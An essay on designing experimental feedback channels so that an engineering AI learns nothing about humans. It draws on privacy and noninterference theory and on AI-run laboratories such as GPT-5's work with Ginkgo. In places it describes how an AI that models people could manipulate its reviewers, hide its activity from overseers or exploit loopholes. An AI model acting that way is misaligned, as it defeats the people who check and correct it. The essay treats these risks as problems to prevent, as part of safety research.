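# Keeping an engineering AI's experimental feedback free of information about humans

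## Why hide humans from an engineering AI, and why is the laboratory the difficult part?

AI safety researchers have proposed building an engineering AI that would design molecules, materials and devices. Its builders would try to keep it from forming any model of human minds, behaviour or institutions. It might then do enormously valuable work while lacking the knowledge it would need to deceive the people in charge of it. But new physical designs need experiments, and the results can contain traces of the people who run them and of their institutions' suppliers, working hours and budgets.

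Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called one version of this idea a "behaviorist genie". A genie, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vocabulary, is an advanced AI that carries out tasks of limited scope for a user. *Behaviorist genie*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, defines the behaviorist kind as an AI that avoids modelling minds in more detail than a short list of approved models allows. The restriction covers humans, other AIs and the AI's own mind. Many of the feared failures seem to depend on a good model of minds; for example, an AI can hardly manipulate its programmers without one. Some achievements large enough to change the world's situation, however, may require only an understanding of material objects and technology. According to the entry, most of the work of making a task-following AI safe would remain, and the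 restriction would rule out many useful jobs.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a proposal closer to present machine learning, called STEM AI. Its developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would use transparency tools, which inspect what goes on inside a model, to make sure that it thinks about nothing else. Hubinger wrote that such a system might bring great benefit by solving purely technical problems such as protein folding and nanotechnology. He also saw weaknesses, including that the model could build other models that do think about people.

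*AI and World Models* (2026) uses a similar label, "Engineer AI", for a different kind of system. This system only creates engineering devices, such as computer programs, together with a theory of each device. But it also discusses with its user what the device should do, so it has to represent something of what users want and is not blind to humans.

### What ignorance of people would buy

*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) makes the case for leaving people out, starting with the problem of checking an AI's work. Suppose engineers want an AI to design a new city's mass transit system. They run it on invented city data and get back reasonable-looking plans, with supporting metrics and arguments. If the AI contains a model of what people approve of, a plan may look good because the AI has fitted it to its reviewers. Without such a model, the same plan is better evidence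 of a good design, because a design that looks good is more likely to be good when the AI has more information about what is good than about what looks good.

Kumar and Garrabrant call this a desire for an independent audit and express it through mutual information, the average number of bits that one variable reveals about another. The more bits an AI's outputs share with its reviewers' judgement, the less useful the review is. A student who has studied only past exam papers poses the same difficulty for an examiner. Some of the problem remains even if the AI knows nothing about people, because engineers who reject flawed designs and then debug the system select, over many rounds, for designs that get past them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be much weaker than the pressure inside an AI that can predict its reviewers.

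(A transit system is an awkward example, as they concede later in the essay, because it exists for passengers and is hard to specify without describing them. A molecular part suits the argument better.)

They also worry about ordinary bugs. Builders may have a correct theory of safe AI and still implement it wrongly, and the faulty behaviour seems more dangerous if it depends on human preferences. Their toy example is a flipped sign in the objective, which makes an AI work against its intended goal. That would be a nuisance if the goal were to solve puzzles, but could be a catastrophe if it were to promote whatever people value.

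An AI with a model of human psychology could also manipulate people more easily. It could infer what mistakes people will make and which loopholes they will overlook, which would help it break into supposedly secure systems, hide its activity from overseers or mislead them outright. "Thoughts on Human Models" describes human modelling as "very close to human manipulation in design space", meaning that a small change could turn a system that predicts people accurately into one that exploits those predictions.

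Kumar and Garrabrant do not present any of this as decisive, but they conclude that builders should model humans either very well or not at all, depending on whether it is a good idea, and so should probably choose early. A model of people that an AI accidentally pieced together from irregularities in its experimental results would satisfy neither policy, because nobody would have designed it and quite possibly nobody would know it existed.

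### Why the AI needs experiments

In the strawberry problem, the standard example of a task that demands advanced nanotechnology, an AI must put two strawberries on a plate that are identical down to the cellular but not the molecular level, and then do nothing else. Yudkowsky explains in MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018) that the task forces the AI to invent its own sophisticated biotechnology. Soares adds in *A central AI alignment problem* that success would show that people can direct the AI and that it is willing to stop.

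If an AI could work out such technology by calculation alone, it would need no laboratory and the difficulty would disappear. *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* gives reasons to doubt this. An experienced engineer can design a complex circuit board that works the first time, but only because the chips on it are thoroughly understood and behave predictably within their specifications. No comparable stock of parts exists for new kinds of nanomachine. The standard model of particle physics very probably covers such machines, but nobody can use it to simulate a large physical system in full, so scientists rely on approximate models that they have checked against experiments.

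Simulating the hour-long assembly of a DNA structure atom by atom would require more than 10<sup>18</sup> steps, because each step covers only about a femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second. Each step also has to account for the forces on all the atoms, including those of the surrounding water. Coarser models, which treat groups of atoms as single units, need far less computation, but finding out where they are wrong generally depends on measurements.

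A commenter under *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process* disputed the conclusion, replying that people in 2008 had said much the same about protein folding, and that AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind program well short of superintelligence, then predicted the structures of biological proteins in general. The example is a fair warning against declaring problems insoluble, but it is much weaker evidence that an AI could skip the laboratory. AlphaFold 2 learned from a database of structures that experimenters had spent decades measuring, and nobody has built such a database for machines that do not exist yet.

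Another commenter expected a superintelligence to need far fewer experiments than people do, since it would make fewer errors in long chains of reasoning and could choose designs that tolerate unknown details. The same commenter quoted Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, on how engineers learn the strength of a given grade of steel. They look it up in a table or pull a sample until it breaks, rather than calculating it, and so "they ask the physical world directly". It is uncertain how many experiments a very capable AI would need, but it seems unlikely that it would need none. According to the nanobot essay, laboratories would have to run precisely specified experiments, build prototypes and report in detail how each one failed.

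Neither Arbital's entry nor Hubinger's account of STEM AI explains how results of this kind would reach the AI. Training data is easier to handle than experimental results. Developers can collect textbooks and tables of constants, strip out authors' names and anecdotes, and inspect what remains for as long as they like before training starts. Experimental results arrive while the AI is at work, are new each time, and answer questions that the AI chose.

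Arbital's list of what a behaviorist genie might require comes closest to this point. One item is a reliable way to tell whenever the AI is trying to model a human, "including modeling something else that was partially affected by humans". Nearly every laboratory measurement is partly affected by humans. The entry also considers having human monitors approve each new subject before the AI thinks about it, and notes that this would take a lot of vigilance if the AI tried to open a new line of thought about humans every second. Removing information about humans from the data before the AI sees it would leave those monitors less to catch.

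### One request and its result

A hypothetical engineering AI needs a rigid bar, some tens of nanometres long, as a part for a larger machine. It plans to make the bar from DNA, which can assemble itself. As a warm solution cools, short strands with suitable sequences bind to chosen partners and fold into the intended shape. The AI plans to test 24 variants, which differ in the sequences of a few strands. The only feedback it needs is the yield of each variant, the fraction of the material that forms correct bars, which amounts to 24 numbers between 0 and 1.

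1. The AI writes a request, its description of the experiment it wants done. People have already left a mark by this stage, because somebody decided what a request may contain. If the form accepts at most 96 samples at once, for instance, the AI can infer something about the equipment (laboratory plates commonly have 96 wells), and if it offers a menu of materials, something about what people sell.

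2. A gatekeeper, the trusted person or program that stands between the AI and the laboratory, translates the request into an order for DNA strands, a plan for mixing them and a cooling schedule. Where the request leaves a gap, the gatekeeper fills it, often with whatever is customary. The gatekeeper may also refuse or ask for a change, and from a refusal on grounds of cost or law the AI could infer that somebody out there has budgets and laws.

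3. A supplier makes and ships the strands. One batch comes late because of a public holiday; for another the supplier substitutes a different grade of purification. The first affects when the AI gets its answer and the second may affect the answer itself.

4. Technicians, meaning any people who carry out laboratory work for the AI, mix and cool the samples. Say that one of them prepares variants 1 to 16 before lunch and a colleague with a slightly different way of using a pipette prepares the last eight afterwards. Variants 17 to 24 come out a few hundredths low, and the DNA has nothing to do with it.

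5. Somebody measures the yields. A common method is to draw the DNA through a slab of gel with an electric field, so that correctly formed parts gather in a sharp band, and to compare the brightness of the band with that of everything else. A person, or software that a person configured, decides where the band ends and whether a smeared sample deserves a second try.

6. The gatekeeper assembles the result record, which is what the AI receives for this one request. Besides the 24 numbers there may be a blank where a technician dropped a tube, a note to explain the blank, and a choice of how many decimal places to give. The record also arrives at a particular hour. If nothing has arrived by Monday, the AI can learn from that as well.

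The feedback channel is everything that passes from the laboratory to the AI in answer to its requests, including timing, format and silence. A human variable is any fact about people or institutions that the AI is not supposed to learn, such as which technician prepared sample 17. A leak is, roughly, any way in which the feedback channel depends on a human variable. The AI's designs might also harm the people who read them, a separate danger that even a perfectly clean feedback channel would not remove.

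Ordinary pressure towards accuracy alone could lead an AI to pick up a leak, even if it had no curiosity about people. In the DNA example, its task is to predict yield from sequence, and its predictions for the last eight variants turn out slightly too high. It cannot tell from a single record whether the sequences are responsible. But if the same dip appears at the seventeenth position in later records, whatever the sequence there, the most accurate predictor of yield will include a quantity that has nothing to do with DNA.

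Such a quantity is still far from a model of a mind. A shift in results after the sixteenth sample could come from a drifting instrument or a lunch break, and an AI with no notion of people would have no particular reason to favor the second explanation. Kumar and Garrabrant hold that even an abstract puzzle with no apparent connection to people carries some information about who set it and why, which makes a perfectly clean channel doubtful. Their essay does not estimate how much an AI could build from such information. The answer must depend on what else the records contain and how many of them the AI can compare.

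## What would it mean for a laboratory result to carry no information about humans?

In 2022 David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher who writes under the name davidad, proposed an informal test for the data that developers give an AI. They should provide only inputs that would be just as likely in another universe, where octopus-like minds with bodies of organosilicon (compounds of carbon and silicon) had built the AI instead. If the inputs would have looked the same whichever species had built the AI, it cannot learn from them which species did. Dalrymple's best example was self-play in Go, in which a program improves by playing against itself and needs no records of human games. (A purist might object that people chose the size of the board.)

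His imaginary universe also has different physics. Its atoms obey the Bohr model of 1913, in which electrons circle the nucleus on fixed orbits, so the test is strict enough to hide biochemistry and virology as well as psychology. One critic doubted that more than a few narrow areas of engineering would be the same under other laws of physics. An engineering AI has to learn real chemistry, so it needs a weaker test in which the octopuses are made of our atoms. For the DNA bars, the test is whether another species' laboratory, given the same request and the same DNA, would have sent back the same result record with the same probability.

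Dalrymple's second condition is that the AI should run as a deterministic computation, with no clock, network connection or source of randomness, on memory that corrects its own errors. Such a program amounts to a mathematical function, which gives the same outputs for the same inputs on any machine that computes it correctly. Apart from the fact that somebody has enough computing power to run it, the AI could therefore learn about its surroundings only from its explicit inputs.

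An experiment cannot meet the condition of determinism. The AI requests an experiment because it cannot compute the answer, so the answer has to come from outside the function. Mixing the same DNA twice also gives slightly different yields. Determinism still has a minor use, because a program that has no clock and is paused until its results arrive cannot measure how long it waited. But determinism offers no protection against what the inputs contain, and a result record is an input. In the laboratory, we therefore have to rely on the octopus test alone, so "just as likely" needs an exact meaning.

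### A formula for a clean channel

Write X for the request, H for the human variable and Y for the result record, counting its time of arrival and any silence as part of Y. The channel is clean if

P(Y | X, H = h) is the same for every value h, and for every sequence of requests.

The vertical bar means "given". For any request the AI makes, the probability of each possible record must be the same for every value of H. This condition doesn't limit how strongly the record depends on the DNA, so a record that meets it can still contain a lot of information about yields.

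The condition covers sequences of records because two records can carry information about humans together even when neither does alone. Suppose 10% of batches of a solution go bad, and a bad batch ruins any test that uses it. One laboratory mixes a fresh batch for every request, while another uses its leftovers on the next request. Any single test fails 10% of the time in both laboratories. But two tests in a row both fail 1% of the time in the first laboratory and 10% of the time in the second, so a double failure is strong evidence that the technicians save leftovers.

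The AI can also choose each request in light of earlier results. *Quantifying Opacity* (2013) describes a security standard for such observers, "nondeducibility on strategies", under which an observer can deduce nothing secret, even with adaptive strategies and an accomplice on the secret side. A clean channel must meet at least the adaptive part of this standard, which means that at every step, given everything the AI has requested and received so far, the probabilities of the next record must not depend on H.

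This requirement is related to noninterference, the security property that changing a secret changes nothing an observer can see. Goguen and Meseguer (1982) introduced it in *Security Policies and Security Models* for computer systems with many users. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does with a given set of commands affects what the second group sees. This holds if deleting the first group's uses of those commands from any command history leaves the second group's outputs unchanged. Goguen and Meseguer wrote that their approach also applies to systems with manual components and to entirely manual ones, which would include a laboratory. However, they set aside the problem of a user who infers forbidden information, logically or statistically, from information the user is allowed to have. An AI that worked out a technician's habits from yields it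 was allowed to see would be doing much the same.

Replacing one technician's actions with another's is a more useful test than deleting them, because deleting them would leave no results. *On Bounding Problems of Quantitative Information Flow* (2011) defines noninterference as the condition that, for any fixed public input, exchanging one secret input for another leaves the program's output unchanged. That definition is for deterministic programs. Laboratory measurements vary from run to run, so the comparison has to be between probabilities. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) extends noninterference to channels of this kind, where an observer repeats an input and counts how often each output appears. The clean-channel condition applies this idea to the laboratory, with facts about people as the secret input.

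### How much does one result leak?

No real laboratory will satisfy the condition exactly. A natural measure of how badly a channel fails is I(H; Y | X), the mutual information between the human variable H and the record Y given the request X. It is zero if H and Y are independent given X, as a clean channel requires.

Suppose two technicians are equally likely to have run a pass/fail test. On identical requests, the careful technician's tests fail 10% of the time and the careless one's fail 20%.

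- Overall, a test fails with probability (0.10 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.15.
- For somebody who does not know the technician, the uncertainty about the result is −0.15 log<sub>2</sub> 0.15 − 0.85 log<sub>2</sub> 0.85 ≈ 0.610 bits.
- For somebody who does know, the same formula gives 0.469 bits with the careful technician and 0.722 bits with the careless one, or 0.595 bits on average.
- The difference, before rounding, is about 0.014 bits.

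Mutual information is symmetric, so the result also reveals 0.014 bits about the technician. Full knowledge of which of the two did the work would be worth one bit, about 70 times as much. A failure raises the probability of the careless technician from 50% to 67%, and a pass lowers it to 47%. An AI that guessed "careless" after every failure and "careful" after every pass would be right 55% of the time, which is barely better than tossing a coin. (Small leaks can add up over thousands of results, which needs a calculation of its own.)

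The request belongs in the formula because the AI knows what it asked for. *NIFuzz* (2025), a paper on measuring leaks in software, describes a program that leaks 0.5 bits on average to an observer who knows their own input. A calculation that ignores that input gives a leak of only about 0.0013 bits.

Even with the request included, mutual information is an average and can mislead. A second laboratory's pass/fail results might reveal nothing about people, except that one record in a thousand accidentally includes a staff number that identifies one person among some 16,000. Such a number carries 14 bits, so the average leak is again 0.014 bits per record, and a reviewer who looked only at the average would rate the two laboratories equal. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) explains that an average suits communications engineers, who use a channel many times, but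 not a case where an adversary sees only one or a few outputs. Smith (2011), in *Quantifying information flow using min-entropy*, also found mutual information unsatisfactory as a measure of security. An average over ordinary requests is also a poor guide to what an AI could learn by searching for the most revealing one. The strict condition avoids these problems because it covers every request and every possible record.

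### Hiding a technician, hiding behaviour, hiding people

The formula leaves the choice of H open, and that choice matters a great deal. The builders might want to hide who did the work, such as which technician prepared sample 17. They might want to hide how people and institutions behave in general, for example that people make more mistakes when tired or that suppliers substitute one grade of material for another. The most ambitious goal would be to hide that people exist at all.

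Privacy research offers a well-developed tool for hiding who did the work. Differential privacy is a guarantee about any procedure M that publishes something from a dataset. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in at most one record, and any set S of possible outputs,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

The numbers ε and δ are small, and the procedure usually achieves the guarantee by adding random noise. Suppose 200 technicians contribute to a year's results, and a "record" is everything one technician contributed. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, replacing one record could make any given output at most about 10.5% more likely. An AI that reads the output could then learn very little about any one technician.

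An engineering AI that receives differentially private results could still learn, for example, that technicians in general spoil 15% of their samples. Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings (2020) stress in *Attribute Privacy* that differential privacy was designed to let analysts learn such facts about a population without exposing individuals. In their example, a differentially private study shows that smoking is associated with lung disease, and a reader then infers that a known smoker is at higher risk.

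Extending the guarantee to cover everybody at once does not help, because the factor e<sup>ε</sup> grows to e<sup>kε</sup> for a group of k records. For all 200 technicians, that is e<sup>20</sup>, or nearly 500 million, which is too large to guarantee anything. In a very small laboratory, say one with two technicians, hiding one of them means hiding about half of the data, and the noise needed to do that would probably obscure the yields too.

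Not all privacy researchers consider this limitation a problem. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) concludes that attacks that recover a general property of a dataset pose no significant privacy risk, because such a property can hardly disclose anything about a particular person. This is reasonable if the aim is to protect patients. For an engineering AI, the priorities are nearly reversed. An AI with no notion of technicians can do little with the fact that technician 57 dropped a tube, but it could build a model from a dependable pattern in how results go wrong.

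Deleting the obvious columns does not remove general patterns either. Zhang and colleagues cite several attacks in which machine-learning models had learned sensitive properties that someone had censored or that seemed irrelevant to the task, because other columns were correlated with those properties. For example, a table of yields with no technician column can still show which results came from a tired technician.

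### Secrets about a whole population

A more flexible framework called Pufferfish, which Kifer and Machanavajjhala introduced, lets the owner of the data say what the secret is. *Pufferfish Privacy Mechanisms for Correlated Data* (2016) lists its three ingredients: a set of possible secrets, a set of pairs of secrets that an adversary should be unable to tell apart, and a class of probability distributions that could plausibly have produced the data. Each distribution stands for something that the adversary might believe. The guarantee has the same shape as that of differential privacy, but compares two secrets instead of two datasets:

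P(M(data) ∈ S | secret 1) ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × P(M(data) ∈ S | secret 2) + δ.

*Privacy Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Population Processes* (2024) explains that when δ = 0, seeing the output can multiply the adversary's odds on one secret over the other by at most e<sup>ε</sup>. Suppose the two secrets are that technicians in general spoil 10% of their tests and that they spoil 20%. One failure doubles the odds in favour of 20%, so a raw pass/fail result satisfies the guarantee only if ε is at least about 0.69. The Pufferfish condition becomes the clean-channel condition when it holds with ε and δ both zero for every pair of secrets and every distribution.

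Pufferfish suits a laboratory better than differential privacy does, at least in principle. *Making Sense of Private Advertising* (2025) explains that differential privacy treats all data as sensitive, while Pufferfish allows some features to be revealed as long as the sensitive ones stay hidden. An engineering AI needs that selectivity because it should learn everything it can about DNA and nothing about technicians.

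Zhang and colleagues used Pufferfish to define two kinds of attribute privacy. Dataset attribute privacy hides a property of a particular sample, such as the fraction of a hospital's patients who have a certain disease, even if everybody knows how common the disease is. Distributional attribute privacy hides the underlying rate. In one of their examples, a series of chemical trials, the secret is whether somebody adds a certain compound with probability 0.2 or 0.8. In a laboratory, dataset attribute privacy would hide how many tubes the technicians spoiled in March, but hiding how often they spoil tubes in general would require the distributional kind.

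One method from the same paper protects a property of the dataset by adding random noise in proportion to how much the expected answer changes with that property, so it adds none if the answer does not depend on it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average yield of a month's samples is 0.02 lower when the pipetting is careless than when it is careful, and that averages are otherwise normally distributed from month to month with a standard deviation of 0.03. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the noise would have a standard deviation of about 0.12. That is six times the effect it is meant to hide, and it could easily hide a real difference of a few hundredths between two designs as well. This suggests that it would be better to make the pipetting consistent than to add noise to the results afterwards.

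In *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms*, Chen and Ohrimenko (2022) used a related definition that needs fewer assumptions about the data. Their methods made a real attack on census data less effective and kept the data much more useful than the group version of differential privacy did. But they assume that a domain expert can write down the possible distributions. In a laboratory, the expert would have to list the ways technicians, managers and suppliers might behave and work out how each would affect the yields. That seems feasible for rates of spoiled tubes, but the list seems open-ended for how institutions behave in general.

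### The variable that never varies

In 2021, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised a more basic difficulty while discussing whether developers could make an AI answer honestly by hiding from it what humans are like. Mutual information is defined for a variable that could have turned out differently, such as which technician ran the test. What humans are like is not such a variable, because nobody can run the whole training process many times in worlds where humans are different. Christiano also doubted the strategy for other reasons, which bear on whether a clean channel is worth its drawbacks.

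If H stands for something that all humans share, it has only one value in any data anyone could collect. Laboratory results then have no uncertainty about H to reduce, so the mutual information between H and the result records is zero whatever the records contain. The condition "the same for every value h" is also trivially met, because there is only one h. A gatekeeper could attach a textbook of human anatomy to every record and the measured leak would still be zero bits.

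In computer security, *On Bounding Problems of Quantitative Information Flow* proves that a deterministic program leaks zero bits if and only if it satisfies noninterference, assuming that every combination of secret and public input has some chance of occurring. That is easy to arrange inside a computer, where a tester can set a secret password to any value, but a tester cannot vary human nature this way.

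Christiano's objection seems to damage the measurement more than the definition. The octopus test also compares humans with something that has never existed, yet most people can follow it. H can stand for the AI's uncertainty about its makers instead of a quantity that varies in the world, and an AI that starts out ignorant of its makers certainly learns something from an anatomy textbook. Pufferfish already allows for adversaries with beliefs of this sort. But to measure the information, somebody has to supply the probability that each record would occur in an octopus laboratory, and there are no data from which to estimate it.

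Another approach is to search the AI itself for forbidden knowledge. *Censoring out-of-domain representations*, a forum post that grew out of a MIRI research workshop, suggested training additional networks to extract information about the outside world from an AI's internal representations, then training the AI to erase whatever they found. One of its examples was an AI that does engineering or chemistry inside a closed box and learns no more about the outside than a simple baseline model contains. A commenter replied that the extracting network would need a precise definition of "outside", because otherwise the AI would learn the best solution that happened not to trigger that network.

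Christiano also argued that such contests work only if the searching network has not already learned the hidden facts, since otherwise its success shows nothing about the AI. But a network trained on questions about humans will have learned the answers. If developers keep it too weak to do so, the AI may be able to disguise the information it holds.

Laboratories differ in their working hours, training, suppliers and habits. In a swap test, an experimenter uses these differences by sending the same requests to two laboratories and comparing the records. The test could reveal leaks about who did the work and about some general human behaviour, but not a trace that every laboratory leaves in the same way.

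Hiding that people exist at all is harder still. *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* (2025) describes attacks that test whether a trait occurs anywhere in a dataset, rather than how often, by comparing a world where its proportion is zero with one where it is higher. In a laboratory, the zero case would be a world with no people behind the results. A fully automated laboratory comes closest, but people designed its robots and chose what to stock.

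### Gravity, 37 °C and the 24-hour day

Earth's gravity affects how fast particles settle in a tube, so an AI could estimate it from enough experiments. Octopuses working on Earth would send back the same figure, but octopuses on a smaller planet would not. The test therefore can't be applied until someone decides what the imaginary builders share with the real ones. Since a human variable is a fact about people or institutions, and gravity is a fact about a planet, the sensible choice is to assume the octopuses are on Earth and allow results that reveal its gravity. The AI could still infer a little from gravity about what sort of creature could live there, but a definition that excluded every clue of this kind would exclude most of physics.

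A temperature of 37 °C is more troublesome. Biologists incubate many samples at 37 °C because it is human body temperature and suits cells and bacteria that live in the body. If the AI asks for 37 °C, the number is part of X, so repeating it in the result reveals nothing new. If the AI asks how well an enzyme works at every temperature from 10 to 60 °C and the best turns out to be 37 °C, that is a property of the enzyme. Octopuses with the same enzyme would find it too, though they might not have stocked that enzyme. But if the request leaves the temperature open, the gatekeeper fills in 37 °C out of habit and the record mentions it, the number leaks information about humans, because octopus chemists might well have a different habit. A comparison between human laboratories would probably miss this leak, because nearly all of them would choose 37 °C.

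Suppose that yields dip slightly every 24 hours. If the building cools at night and the DNA folds less well in the cold, the cause is the Earth's rotation, and the octopuses' results would dip too. If the night shift is short of staff, the cause is human. If both are true, only part of the dip is a leak, and the gatekeeper cannot tell from the yields alone how large that part is. A laboratory that controlled and recorded the temperature could separate the two causes. A dip every seven days would be easier to attribute to humans, since it is hard to think of a chemical or physical cause that would repeat weekly.

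In all three cases, how the number got into the record matters more than the number itself. This suggests the gatekeeper could go through the record and keep only what the request, the material or the recorded physical conditions explain. Listing every fact about humans and checking that each is absent is hopeless. A commenter on *Censoring out-of-domain representations* likewise expected a list of permitted knowledge to be far more reliable than a list of forbidden knowledge.

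The rule still leaves conventions that every experiment needs, such as how to write a number. A yield of 0.83 is in base ten, very likely because people have ten fingers. Similarly, a critic pointed out that overflows and rounding errors in Dalrymple's deterministic programs can reveal what kind of processor runs them. Dalrymple answered that binary is such a natural way to represent information that he would expect to find it in other universes too. Later comments granted this, but objected that the finer details of a number format are less natural and that each reveals a few more bits. The gatekeeper could likewise send yields as binary fractions, but would still have to choose how many digits to give.

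## What do AI systems and laboratories send each other today?

Several laboratories already run experiments chosen by an AI, and their published accounts describe what the AI and the laboratory send each other. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes the basic cycle of a self-driving laboratory. An algorithm picks the next experiment based on the data so far, the laboratory turns that choice into a protocol, automated equipment carries it out, and the results update the algorithm's model. Increasingly, large language models connect the algorithm to the laboratory's software.

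These systems show what a laboratory sends back to an AI when nobody tries to keep information about humans out of the results. The main examples run on language models trained on human text, so the models contained information about technicians, holidays and budgets before the first experiment began.

### Human hands: OpenAI and Red Queen Bio

In 2025 Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, tested whether OpenAI's language model GPT-5 could improve a standard cloning method. The method joins a gene to a small ring of DNA and puts the ring into bacteria, which copy it as they grow into colonies. More colonies mean the method worked better.

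In OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), GPT-5 proposed 8 to 10 variants of the joining reaction in each of five rounds, 44 in all, and 13 variants of the second step in a single round. Scientists tested them by hand and uploaded the colony counts relative to the standard method. The best results of each round went into the prompt for the next. The prompts followed a fixed form, and people added only clarifying questions. The best combination produced 79 times as many correct clones as the standard method from the same amount of DNA.

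A record of this kind contains only what went into the tube and how many colonies came out, but the laboratory's circumstances still affected it. If a reaction needed a custom reagent that was not on hand, the scientists moved it to a later round, so the order of the results depended partly on what was in stock. They also measured each variant only once in the first screen, and many of the top eight did less well when retested. OpenAI suspects that one family of reactions was very sensitive to the condition of the cells or to how people handled the DNA afterwards, and that a single lucky result could advance the whole family to the next round. Some of GPT-5's later proposals may therefore have been influenced by how someone handled a sample.

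The project also had people and a robot each run the standard method and one of GPT-5's early variants. The robot got only about a tenth as many colonies, but the variant beat the standard method by a factor of 2.39 when people did the work and 2.13 when the robot did. An AI could easily have told from the raw counts whether a person or the robot had run the experiment. From the ratios, it would have had to notice a difference of about 11%, which is hard when single measurements vary so much. Dividing by a control that the same person or robot prepared removes any error that affects both samples in the same proportion. One comparison can't show how often that will work, but the result is encouraging for such a simple step.

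### Robot hands: OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks

OpenAI's second loop was much larger. It connected GPT-5 to a cloud laboratory, an automated laboratory that customers control remotely through software, at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks in Boston. The task was to make a protein as cheaply as possible in a mixture of cell extract, DNA and chemicals, without living cells. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues report six steps over six months, in which the laboratory tested 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates. Including their other experiments, the total was about 36,000 mixtures on more than 580 plates.

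For each plate, GPT-5 sent a structured text file that listed the reagents and volumes for 78 mixtures, each to be made four times. A program checked the file against rules on layout, volumes and available reagents, and other software turned the approved design into instructions for the robots. Together, these programs did much of what a gatekeeper would do. However, GPT-5 still received a good deal of information about the outside world, because the list of available reagents included prices and the goal was to minimise dollars per gram.

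In the first three steps, GPT-5 got back a file of protein titers, the grams of protein per litre of mixture. From the fourth step on, the researchers also sent:

- raw fluorescence readings, from which they calculated the titers
- results from positive and negative controls
- measures of how well each plate's calibration curve fitted
- the lot numbers of the reagents
- errors in liquid handling
- instrument protocols and settings
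- the actual incubation times, which could differ from the planned 20 hours when the laboratory was busy.

GPT-5 also wrote laboratory notebook entries, and people acted on them. In early entries, it criticised the large differences between copies of the same mixture, whose standard deviation could exceed 40% of the mean. Ginkgo's staff diluted some stock solutions and changed others, and the typical standard deviation fell to 17% of the mean. GPT-5 suggested more than 20 new reagents. The staff bought those they could and added them to the menu, but they could not buy most of the enzymes it suggested. Even an AI that had never heard of people could notice that the data improved after it criticised the variation and that reagents it suggested were added to the menu, and it might reasonably conclude that something was reading its notes.

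The best mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the previous benchmark of $698 set by Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford, and its titer was 27% higher. Jewett called the new result "a pretty big deal" in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. All the authors were current or former employees of the two companies, which also paid for the work.

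Performance jumped in the fourth step, when the longer records began. A designer of a clean channel would want to remove the lot numbers and error logs, but it is hard to tell how much these contributed to the jump because the researchers changed several other things at the same time. They gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing Jewett's benchmark, and they improved the DNA and the cell extract. Costs had already fallen from step to step while GPT-5 was receiving little more than titers, so a sparse record was enough for at least some progress.

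### Laboratories that show the AI their instruments

*An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoDNA, a system built at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which several language-model agents share the work. A user types a request in ordinary language. The agents plan a procedure, write code for the instruments, run it and decide from the results what to change. In one test, they improved a method of building DNA with enzymes. Over a few rounds, they changed the washing solution, added a detergent and raised several concentrations, and the yield for each added DNA letter rose from 93% to about 98%.

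The agents receive validated results, the current status of every instrument and an inventory of reagents. Several users share the instruments, so if one user's experiment needs a heater that is already in use, the agents rewrite the procedure for another instrument that can hold the same temperature. An AI that manages such a queue has to represent that other users want the heater. *Artificial intelligence and automation in enzyme engineering* describes another recent system whose agents read instrument status directly. Developers therefore seem to be giving AI systems a fuller view of the laboratory, but keeping feedback free of information about humans requires a more limited one.

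In a more promising example from a chemistry laboratory, *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an AI agent that requested measurements within limits people had set. It received data from a mass spectrometer, which identifies molecules by their mass, and from a detector that records how a sample absorbs light. The agent used these data to rank a set of oxidants and identify the experiments that had failed. Its ranking matched the one from a conventional analysis script, and organic chemists confirmed its judgements about failures. An engineering AI may therefore be able to recognise some failures from instrument data, without a technician's explanation.

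### Which items carry facts about people?

| What the AI receives | Where | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Raw colony counts | Red Queen Bio | Whether a person or a robot did the work |
| Order of results | Red Queen Bio | Which reagents the laboratory keeps in stock |
| Reagent menu and prices | Ginkgo | What suppliers sell, and for how much |
| Lot numbers | Ginkgo | When a new delivery came into use |
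| Liquid-handling errors | Ginkgo | How the staff prepared the solutions, as well as faults in the machines |
| Actual incubation time | Ginkgo | How much other work the laboratory had |
| Instrument protocols and settings | Ginkgo | The habits of the people who wrote them |
| Instrument status | AutoDNA | Demand from other users |
| Reagent inventory | AutoDNA | When people order and restock |

(The raw counts are in the table because of the robot comparison; GPT-5 itself received counts relative to the standard method.)

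GPT-5 would interpret most of these items immediately because its training data describes suppliers and busy laboratories. An AI with no concept of people would treat a lot number as an arbitrary label that sometimes helps predict the yield. It would need many records to infer that suppliers exist, and might never do so.

Several of these items also help explain the chemistry. A mixture that incubates for 30 hours may well contain more protein than one that incubates for 20, and an AI that isn't given the true time could attribute the difference to a reagent. Deleting the time would hide the laboratory's workload from the record, but the incubation time would still affect the titers. Keeping the time fixed would be better, because there would then be no variation to report.

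### Would full automation remove the people?

Using a robot would remove some traces of the people in the lab. In the example of the DNA bars, variants 17 to 24 came out low because a colleague who pipetted differently took over at lunch. If a robot's results dipped after the sixteenth sample, the likely cause would be the machine.

But present automated laboratories still depend on a surprising number of people. Smith and colleagues write that human intervention at Ginkgo was largely limited to preparing, loading and unloading reagents and supplies. Their list of who did what gives a better idea of the scale:

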